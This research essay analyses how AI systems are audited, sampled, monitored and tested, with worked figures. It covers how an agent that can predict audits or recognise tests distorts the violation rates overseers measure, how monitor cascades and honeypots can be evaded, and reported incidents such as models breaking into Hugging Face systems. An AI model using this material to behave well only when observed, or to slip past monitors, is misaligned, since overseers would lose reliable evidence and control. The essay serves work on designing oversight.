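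A tax office could therefore audit some returns purely at random, whatever their score. No amount of searching would help a taxpayer evade these audits, but relying on them alone to deter fraud would be extremely expensive. The US civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so the formula requires an audit rate above 1/1.75, or 57%. No tax office audits close to that share of returns. Tax offices rely heavily on employers and banks to report people's income directly, which reduces how much income taxpayers can misreport.

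### Firms that redesign a violation

A company under investigation can often change its conduct just enough to make the regulator start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that chooses how much to invest in detection and a firm that decides, after each sanction, whether to pay for a redesign. When the law limits the size of sanctions, the firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely.

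Investment in monitoring may not reduce harm until it passes a threshold. Suppose a violation earns a firm 10 a month, each sanction costs it 20, and each redesign of the violation costs 30. Another redesign is worthwhile if the new version will last more than five months. If a regulator invests enough to cut the time it takes to recognise each version from a year to six months, it will handle twice as many cases, but the harm will continue without a break. The firm has reason to stop only when recognition takes less than five months. If AI cuts the firm's redesign cost from 30 to 5, the regulator must recognise each version in less than two and a half months.

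Jin and colleagues also find that AI monitoring can cause congestion when a person has to review whatever the AI flags. In that case the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the AI flags, matters as much as the detection rate, and sometimes more. Suppose firms submit 100,000 filings a month, of which 1,000 contain violations, and the staff can review 1,000. An AI that flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the innocent filings produces 5,850 flags, so the staff will find about 154 violations. Raising the detection rate to 99% brings that to 167, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead brings it to 476.

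Firms that can write filings automatically may make the congestion worse, deliberately or not. If the number of innocent filings doubled, the original system would find only 83 violations. A violator's chance of being caught would fall from 15% to 8%, even if the law, the penalty and the regulator's software stayed the same.

An auditor that announces which periods it will examine is much less likely to catch misreporting. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports a figure to a regulator twice a year for six years. The regulator audits four of the twelve reports. When the firm knew which four, it exaggerated the figure by five percentage points in the other eight, and the audits never caught it. Burnat and Davidson also tested two strategies with the random selection kept private. One firm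 always exaggerated, and the other guessed which four reports would be audited and was honest only in those. The audits caught both in all 30 runs.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on the firm's strategy. A firm that tries to guess which four of the twelve rounds will be audited escapes only if it gets all four right, a 1 in 495 chance. A firm that exaggerates in only one round escapes two times out of three. The simulation used no data from real firms and gave the firm no reason to prefer one strategy over another, so it shows the value of secrecy but doesn't show how real firms behave.

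The simulated firm could also escape detection by supplying fewer records. The auditor allowed for sampling error, so for a reported figure of 50% it tolerated a discrepancy of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 records and 9.8 with 100. By supplying only 100, the firm could exaggerate by five points in every audited round and stay within the tolerance. Requiring at least 500 records exposed this at the first audit, but would also penalise an honest firm with few customers.

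### What a penalty means for an AI system

A fine has no effect on a program that owns nothing, and deleting one copy of a model leaves the others running. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), assumes that the overseer can't punish the AI and has to rely on hiding which tasks are tests.

Training offers something closer to a penalty. In the narrow sense used by Agarwal and colleagues, a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. A penalty is then a change to the model's weights, which every later copy inherits. This is more thorough than human deterrence in one way, since convicting one burglar doesn't change the dispositions of all the others. But the penalty works only while training continues, or to the extent that its effects last.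 An audit can't further penalise a finished model that won't be retrained, unless its owner restricts or withdraws it.

Their model has a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. Misbehaviour, such as bluffing, brings the solver some extra reward, because people often prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Let r be the auditor's reward for a catch, c the cost of an audit, and f the auditor's penalty for challenging a good answer. At equilibrium the solver misbehaves with probability

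(c + f)/(r + f)

With r = 20, c = 3 and f = 0, the formula gives 15%, as in the inspection game above. Setting f to 5 to discourage needless challenges raises the result to 32%. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula, so the paradox of penalties also applies to AI training. An overseer could end up with a system that looks safe while training steadily weakens the auditor.

The two models also won't necessarily settle at the equilibrium, because training changes them gradually and each keeps reacting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a third program, the controller, adjust the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to, and the other, the auditor, tried to write a test that would expose a bug. Over 80 rounds, with the controller choosing among eight sets of rewards, the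 share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, it stayed around 60%.

On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a version trained with simple fixed rewards. But it also solved fewer problems, because it declined far more often. Each method had only one training run, and code is unusually easy to check. The experiment supports the claim that rewards should respond to both models, but it is weak evidence that audits would deter a capable system from hiding something.

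The obvious danger of audits is that they encourage concealment. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), concealed cheating beats open cheating whenever the penalty it escapes exceeds the cost of concealment. At an audit rate of 10% and a total loss of 100 from an audit, concealment that always works is worth up to 10, and doubling the loss doubles that value. Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" for cases where offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that a training penalty may teach evasion in the same way if it is the only sanction. *Norms at a Price* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when it expects detection, since both earn the same rewards. That seems right about what can be inferred from the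 rewards, but it doesn't follow that training usually produces the second kind of model, and the paper itself allows that compliant systems may result.

### How many audits are enough

Overseers can also use audits to estimate how often violations happen. The rule of thumb for repeated attempts applies here too, so if 3,000 randomly chosen cases are all clean, the overseer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

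AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research at these companies and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI help. Work on a piece would stop if nobody could explain it. Small samples are enough for this purpose. If 10% of a company's projects are ones that nobody understands, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. These audits also penalise people, who can anticipate a penalty, and the paper cites experiments in which people who felt accountable checked automated systems more carefully.

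The sample size needed to establish a given limit on the violation rate hardly depends on the total number of actions. About 3,000 clean audits establish the same 0.1% limit for a hundred thousand actions or a billion. But 0.1% of a billion is a million violations. To show that there were fewer than 1,000, an overseer would need three million clean audits, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. An AI agent can easily act so often that even a low violation rate allows many violations, and the main constraint is then the overseer's attention rather than the agent's.

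### Keeping the draw secret

All these figures assume that violations are as common in audited cases as in the rest. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) works out how wrong the estimate can be if an AI agent can partly predict which cases the overseer will audit.

Let p be the audit rate, a the agent's violation rate in audited cases, and u its rate in unaudited ones. The true overall rate is p × a + (1 − p) × u. The overseer sees only audited cases and so estimates a, which is too low by

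(1 − p) × (u − a)

Let D measure how well the agent can tell audited cases from unaudited ones before it acts. D is the largest difference, over all signs the agent might look for, between the chance of seeing the sign in an unaudited case and the chance of seeing it in an audited one. It is 0 if the two kinds of case look the same and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. Because the agent decides what to do from what it sees, u − a can't exceed D. The measured violation rate can therefore be too low by as much as (1 − p)D, and an agent that violates only when a case looks more likely to be unaudited will reach this limit.

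Zhu and colleagues simulate the extreme, in which an agent knows exactly which cases will be audited. At an audit rate of 20%, the agent attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 cases, but the overseer estimated that rate at 0.0%. The upper end of the 95% confidence range was only 6.1%.

Real models exploited the same advantage much less. The researchers planted instructions in the material GPT-4.1 mini was reading, telling it to leak information but hold back in audited cases, and made it obvious which cases were audited. Across 560 combinations of task and attack, the model committed violations in 22.1% of unaudited cases and 14.6% of audited ones, a difference of 0.075, although D was 1. That difference was still enough to make the overseer's upper bound too low. In a live run of 4,000 cases, the overseer calculated a violation rate of at most 19.0%, but the actual rate was 20.5%.

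The model held back because an attacker had told it to, and the researchers didn't establish that it would do so unprompted. But GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so the 0.075 is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do. The limit of (1 − p)D doesn't depend on the agent's ability or motives, so it is the safer number for planning.

Auditing more cases is a poor remedy. If the agent can always tell when it is being audited, the overseer must audit 95% of cases to bring the possible error down to five points. Moderate increases can even make matters worse, because a larger sample narrows the stated margin of error faster than it reduces the bias, leaving the overseer more confident in a number that is still too low. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini's results, raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% made the overseer's upper limit wrong after about 1,600 cases instead of 4,900. Better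 statistical methods can't recover the true figure from audited cases alone. The best correction is to add (1 − p)D to the upper limit, which requires knowing a ceiling on D.

Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, which shows that random oversight deters a self-interested agent only if the agent can't learn beforehand whether it will be audited. Even a small hint can defeat it. In the example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, an overall audit rate of 11% makes violations unprofitable, but an agent with a hint that lowers the chance to 9% can expect to profit from one. An overseer who can't rule out such hints therefore has to audit more often than the formula suggests.

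If the overseer randomly decides whether to audit an act only after the agent has acted, the agent cannot discover the result in advance, and D is 0 for that act however closely the agent watches. Tax offices already choose returns after people file them, but they lose this benefit to the extent that they choose by a fixed formula, because anyone who knows the formula can work out the result beforehand. Adding a fresh secret random number to the choice restores the benefit.

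Auditing an action afterward can't prevent it. If the agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, the audit can only report it. Some overseers also can't keep the records that a later audit needs, or must judge an action against circumstances that the action changes. These overseers can audit actions beforehand if audited and unaudited cases look the same to the agent, but Zhu and colleagues found this hard to achieve even on a system they had built themselves. They suggest deciding at random, separately for each action, whether to audit it, so that earlier decisions don't reveal whether the action that matters will be audited. The audits then give a violation rate per action, which an agent can lower by adding harmless actions, so the overseer also has to count the actions.

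The overseer has to prevent acts that no later penalty could put right. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) compared prevention with deterrence in a simulated society of AI agents. Deterrence reduced crime among most of the agents, but even when proof of guilt was certain, it didn't change the behaviour of the main offender, whose prompt had steered it towards crime. Rules built into the permitted types of action stopped harmful actions whatever the agents tried. The study used a single model and fairly short runs, and the agents had no way to attack the rules.

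## Reading a sample of what deployed AI systems do

Companies that run AI systems have far more to audit than a tax office, because deployed models handle billions of requests a day. In the companies' published accounts, programs do most of the reading and people look at what the programs flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines such a system for models used inside the company. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it runs, come first. Another model then reviews the behaviour, automated agents investigate it, and people respond.

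OpenAI also has reasoning models read real conversations for failures that nobody thought to test for. The models look for signs that a user did not get help, including signs the user may not have noticed giving.

Random samples are still a good way to measure averages. To estimate how much its first screening system would add to computing costs, Anthropic measured the length of 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from Claude.ai (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A sample of that size is large enough for this purpose, but it has only a 0.1% chance of including something that happens once in a million exchanges.

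### What reading 1% catches

Suppose an overseer reads a random 1% of an AI agent's actions and recognises every bad one. If the agent copies a customer database in 500 separate requests, the overseer has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of catching at least one of them. If the agent deletes the only backup with a single command, the chance of catching it is 1%. To raise that chance to 95%, the overseer would have to read 95% of the agent's actions.

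Even in the first case, the overseer usually catches the agent late. On average, the agent's hundredth bad request is the first to appear in the sample. An overseer who reads the sample as it comes in can still save most of the database at that point. But an agent making ten requests a minute finishes all 500 in 50 minutes, so an overseer who reads the sample once a week is too late to prevent the loss.

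The 99.3% also depends on how many steps the adversary needs, which the overseer doesn't control. A person copying records by hand may need 500 steps, while a program may be able to export the whole database in one. Automation usually helps an adversary by letting it make more attempts, but it can also help it evade sampling by reducing the number of steps. If the 500 requests look so ordinary that a reader would recognise only one in ten as suspicious, the chance of discovery falls to 39%.

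### Tests with thousands of prompts

A similar problem arises before release. Suppose one request in a million leads a model to do something dangerous. A test with 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of revealing this, but a billion requests from the public will produce the behaviour about 1,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests in which none occur. Their method relies on the randomness in a model's answers. The same prompt may get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer, so every prompt has its own probability p of producing the behaviour, even if a single try shows nothing. The forecast has four steps:

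1. Estimate p for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of each prompt's rarity (the worst of 1,000 prompts counts as a one-in-1,000 prompt) and fit a straight line.
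4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, p will be about one in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

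The team tested this on prompts, written by another model, that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is. Across all the test sizes, the team's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

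The method also did well at forecasting how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, though such answers may poorly predict what a model does in open-ended work. A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it still gives a developer much more information than a test that found no failures.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the real ones and that users don't adapt. They estimate the worst of 100,000 prompts drawn blindly, but someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep the prompts that nearly worked and vary them, so they may find an equally bad prompt in far fewer tries. They can also repeat a prompt. If its p is one in 60, 180 repeats give a 95% chance of success. The method therefore predicts accidents among ordinary users better than the results of a determined search, which a program can continue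 much longer than a person can. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They suggest tracking the highest p in live traffic as a running warning, which would at least include the prompts that adversaries send.

### The falling cost of screening everything

An overseer can avoid the weakness of a 1% sample by screening every exchange. Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers, programs trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, to do this. It has concentrated them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised AI chip, summarises the results. In a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, the first version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra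 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. That would reduce the added computing from 23.7% to about 0.8%, which is consistent with the estimate of roughly 1% that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. Let a be the cost of a quick first look at an exchange, b the cost of a thorough check, and f the share of exchanges that go on to the thorough check. The average cost per exchange is

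a + f × b

In an intermediate version of the system, a was about a third of b and f was about 10%, so the average compute was 0.43b, more than three-quarters of it for the first look. The final version uses a probe for the first look instead. The probe uses calculations the model has already done, so a is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute fell to about 0.055b, an eighth of the intermediate version's. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

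*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces such cascades to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures. The program discarded most candidates with a test that took little computation and reserved the rest of its computation for the ambiguous ones.

The new system was also harder to break. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. But those testers had limited time. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. If one attempt in 198,000 finds a serious weakness in the final version, a program making three attempts a second has a 95% chance of finding one in about 55 hours, unless the provider bans its accounts first.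 One discovery is too little evidence to estimate that rate precisely, but it suggests that serious weaknesses exist and are rare.

An adversary may need to evade only the low-compute probe, because exchanges that score below its threshold never reach the thorough check.

Monitors that cover all of a company's AI traffic can still miss bad requests. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, ask developers to support two separate claims, that monitors cover every internal use of a model and that they would detect an agent running without authorisation. The difference matters most for repeated harm, because a monitor that fails to recognise one bad request may miss 500 like it. A company can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the traffic that its monitors passed, which gives each of the 500 requests its own chance of being read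 carefully. OpenAI says its evaluations of its monitors include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

The figure of 1% also applies only to screening for dangerous requests. Judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions can require reading a long series of actions and knowing what its user wanted. OpenAI monitors all the work its Astra model does with tools for outside customers, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing, according to *Exstill*. Agents may also be getting harder to monitor, however much computing is used. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

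### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a monitor screens 10 million actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Checking those 10,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working full days. The overseer would run short of attention, as the regulator did when too many filings were flagged.

Suppose the staff can read only 500 alerts a day, chosen at random, and the monitor flags 90% of truly dangerous actions. A single dangerous action then has about a 4.5% chance of reaching a person. That is 900 times the chance if the same staff read 500 of the 10 million actions at random, but much lower than the 90% one might expect when the monitor checks every action.

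If a second, more careful automated reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms remain, which one person can check in a little over eight hours. The dangerous action now has an 81% chance of reaching that person. This is the argument for using as many layers as OpenAI does, but each layer that can dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a real one. If four layers each keep 90% of the real alarms, a person sees only 66% of them.

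These figures assume that the layers make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar data may well miss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. A reviewer that works differently from the first monitor therefore adds more than a second copy of that monitor would.

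Automatic blocking avoids the queue, since nobody has to read an alert before the system acts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes using monitoring both to trigger automated safeguards and to call for human review. Blocking shifts the burden of false alarms from the overseer to the users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 10 million exchanges produce 5,000 refusals, and at 0.38% they produce 38,000. A refusal may only annoy someone asking a chemistry question, but stopping an agent halfway through a company's payroll could do real damage.

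Without automatic blocking, an agent can take many actions while people decide how to respond. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. Rein notes that current AI systems leave plenty of evidence and seem bad at hiding it, but warns that this may change. He wants developers to protect the software that records and displays an agent's actions as carefully as any other security system, because an agent that can alter the record can mislead everyone who relies on it.

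A detailed record also doesn't ensure a quick response. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally without the company's usual safeguards broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report says the company recognized its likely link to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

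### Limits that work when nobody notices

Some protections limit the damage even if every monitor fails, much as a cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights. They can also make sampling more effective by forcing the adversary to act more often. Suppose a company lets its agents make payments, and its bank refuses to send more than $10,000 a day for all of them together. The agents can no longer make a single bad payment of $1 million, which a 1% sample would miss 99% of the time. If the bank also limits each payment to $100, stealing $1 million would take 10,000 payments, and a 1% sample would almost certainly include some of them.

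Making an action reversible makes harm much easier to notice, though someone still has to notice it. If deleted files go to storage that the agent can't empty for 30 days, staff have a month to realise that their files are missing, and they don't need to spot the bad command among millions of others. A delay also gives a slow reviewer time. A three-hour hold would be long enough for the response in Rein's example, which took about two hours and 48 minutes. But a delay achieves nothing if nobody looks before it ends, so it protects less reliably than a limit on what the agent can do.

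Developers already use some of these measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research, and supplementing monitoring with safeguards that block actions. After agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

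Limits also slow down honest work, and a person has to approve exceptions such as a $50,000 bill. If 1% of 10 million daily actions need approval and each takes a minute, the company needs more than 1,600 hours of staff time a day, and tired staff will approve things they haven't read. Keeping irreversible actions rare helps. For instance, a company can let agents draft messages freely but send them only to colleagues. The company can restore a file that an agent deletes, but it can't undo the leak if the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, so it has to keep that file out of the agent's reach or hold outgoing messages until someone has checked them.

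## Honeypots and disguised tests

Monitors have to pick out a few bad actions from millions of ordinary ones. A decoy makes this easier because it has no legitimate use, so almost anyone who touches it deserves investigation. Network administrators set up fake machines called honeypots to expose intruders, and AI developers stage opportunities for misbehaviour to see whether a model takes them.

Decoys work better against an intruder who tries everything. Suppose 5 of the 100 machines on a company's network are decoys. An intruder who connects to one machine at random has a 5% chance of touching a decoy. The chance rises to 68% with 20 machines and 100% with all of them. A program that probes indiscriminately is therefore more likely to be detected than a person who looks at a few machines and leaves.

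Decoys assume a different limit on attention, that the intruder won't study each machine closely enough to tell which are fake. In a network of 100 machines with five decoys, an intruder who can identify the decoys can attack the other 95 without setting off their alarms. If studying a machine takes half an hour, a person needs 50 hours to study all 100, while 100 copies of an AI agent could finish in half an hour. Inside a private network, studying the machines is itself risky, because nobody has a reason to connect to a decoy, so even one connection is suspicious. On the open internet, programs constantly scan every address, so one more connection to a honeypot gives its owner very little information.

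### Finding honeypots across the internet

*Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) showed that a program could find honeypots across the whole internet without studying each one. Attackers had been looking for honeypots by logging in, running commands and examining the results, so developers had made the results more realistic. But the popular honeypots handled connections with ready-made software libraries, which replied slightly differently from real servers before anyone had logged in.

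For SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, the researchers sent more than 11 million different messages to each of 14 programs, including real servers and honeypots, and chose the message that drew the most distinctive replies. Using that message and similar tests for two other protocols, they scanned 78% of all IPv4 addresses and found 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds.

At one setting, the method mistook 1.83% of honeypots for real servers and 1.83% of real servers for honeypots (its equal error rate). If it worked equally well on the company's 100 machines without itself raising an alarm, an intruder who attacked every machine that seemed real would reach about 93 of the 95 real ones, with less than a 9% chance of attacking a decoy.

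Vetterl and Clayton argued that small patches could not fix this, because the fault lay in how developers had built the honeypots. Many owners weren't installing patches anyway. Of 758 honeypots running an older program called Kippo, 72% were still open to a detection method published 44 months earlier. In a follow-up, *Counting Outdated Honeypots*, Vetterl, Clayton and Walden again found thousands of recognisable honeypots over a year of scans. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis found 1.8 million badly configured devices in an internet scan and filtered out 8,192 honeypots before analysing the rest. An attacker could filter out honeypots too. These results are weak evidence about today's honeypots, but they show that a decoy can fool people for years even when a program can detect it with one message.

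A company can instead use a real machine as the decoy and let intruders take full control of it. This leaves fewer differences between the decoy and an ordinary machine for intruders to find. But they can then use the decoy to send spam or attack other people, and Vetterl and Clayton note that many owners can't accept that risk.

### Nineteen false passwords

It is easier to make a convincing fake password than a convincing fake computer. A site normally stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on their own machine, where no lockout applies, then log in with any passwords they recover.

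Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed storing 20 hashes for each user, one of the real password and 19 of false ones called honeywords. A login then works as follows:

1. The site hashes the word that someone typed and looks for the result among that user's 20 hashes. If it isn't there, the site refuses the login.
2. If it is there, the site sends its position in the list to a separate server, the honeychecker, which stores only the position of the real password.
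3. If the positions differ, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

The user still remembers one password and needn't know that the others exist. A thief who recovers all 20 words can't tell which is real, so trying one has a 95% chance of raising the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 1 in 400, and for ten accounts about 1 in 10 trillion. Faster hardware lets the thief recover the 20 words sooner but doesn't help in picking the real one.

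This requires the 20 words to be equally plausible, and Juels and Rivest define a measure of how close a method comes to that. A method of generating honeywords is ε-flat if, whatever strategy a thief uses, a thief who tries a word has at most an ε chance of picking the real one. The thief therefore sets off the alarm with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With 20 words, the lowest possible ε is 1/20, and a method that achieves it is perfectly flat.

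The definition covers only thieves who decide to try because a thief can also skip an account. Suppose a million users have honeywords that a thief can't tell from the real password, except for 1,000 users whose passwords fit them so well that the thief can be 99.9% sure which word is real. Averaged over all users, the thief's best guess is right only 5.1% of the time. But a thief who attacks just those 1,000 accounts has a 37% chance of getting into all of them without setting off an alarm. Finding them means comparing 20 million words with what is known about each user, which is impractical by hand but easy for a program. A designer who checks honeywords by asking a few people to spot the real password is again assuming that the thief has limited attention.

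Honeywords, or decoy passwords, can reveal a large theft even if they are poorly disguised. Juels and Rivest suggest that a 25% chance of detection per attempt may be enough, since an attacker who tries ten accounts would then have a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The method makes the password file 20 times larger and requires a second server, the honeychecker. If only the honeychecker's data leaks, passwords are at worst as safe as they were without honeywords, but a thief who steals both sets of data knows which passwords are real. If an alarm locks the account, anyone who can guess a honeyword can lock the user out, a drawback shared with other lockouts.

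### Tests that models recognise

Disguised tests of AI models must also be indistinguishable from real use, and most aren't. Anthropic used to test its models with three families of invented scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company didn't publish the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

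*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of models' ability to recognize tests, by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025. Nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

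Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, chosen from a list of 20 as the ones that model answered best. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores can be converted into D, the measure of how well an agent can tell audited cases from unaudited ones. If a model's AUROC is A, then D is at least

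1 − √(2(1 − A))

For a score of 0.89, D is at least 0.53. Since the misbehaviour rate in real use can exceed the rate in tests by up to D, a model that never misbehaved in these tests could in principle misbehave in half of its real conversations. That is an extreme case. The models read finished transcripts and answered a direct question, whereas a model in the middle of a task has seen less and may not be thinking about tests. Li and colleagues point out that the public conversations they used may not resemble any one company's traffic, and that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

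In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations from OpenAI's traffic. They also searched the reasoning the model had written while working, without being asked about tests. It mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming (covertly working against its developers) and in 0.018% of real conversations.

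Other measurements of how often models write, unprompted, that they are being tested vary widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rise from 20% to 80% during training. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which tested models for something else, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, but noted that it is only a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

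The rate at which models mention being tested is a lower bound on how often they suspect it, and that bound may be getting less useful. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, so a model's failure to mention a test is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect one.

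### What a clean result is worth

METR is an organisation that tests leading AI models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) states, in its account of December to February, that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and can, and do, choose to behave better during tests. The report gives no figures for this claim. If the claim is right, good behaviour in tests may reveal little about behaviour elsewhere.

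Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would misbehave in 5% of the situations where it believed nobody was checking, and a 90% chance that it would never misbehave. The developer runs 100 tests, and the model behaves well in all of them. A bad model that couldn't recognise tests would have only a 0.6% chance of a clean record, so the developer should now put the chance of a bad model at about 0.07%. If a bad model would recognise 99% of the tests and behave well in those, it would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the developer's estimate should fall only from 10% to 9.6%. Getting it down to 0.07% would then take about 10,000 tests, and no number of tests would be enough if the model recognised every one.

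Bad behaviour in a recognisable test is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues note that a model may do something harmful because it has worked out that the situation is simulated and nobody will suffer.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it had the opposite effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings, including that the model Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests more often when it said it was being tested. But the same review cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff on models with downloadable weights, in which inserting statements about being tested into a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. According to *A Model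 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about tests that a model picks up in training may make it behave more safely in them even if it never mentions being tested. Experiments that edit only the written reasoning would not detect this.

METR's statement therefore doesn't seem to apply to every model and test. But a developer usually can't tell in advance whether a model is an exception, and OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining is probably right when recognition is common and nobody has measured its effect.

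Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by intervening inside the model. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. It is also unclear whether the adjustment would work as well on a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

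### Tests built from real conversations

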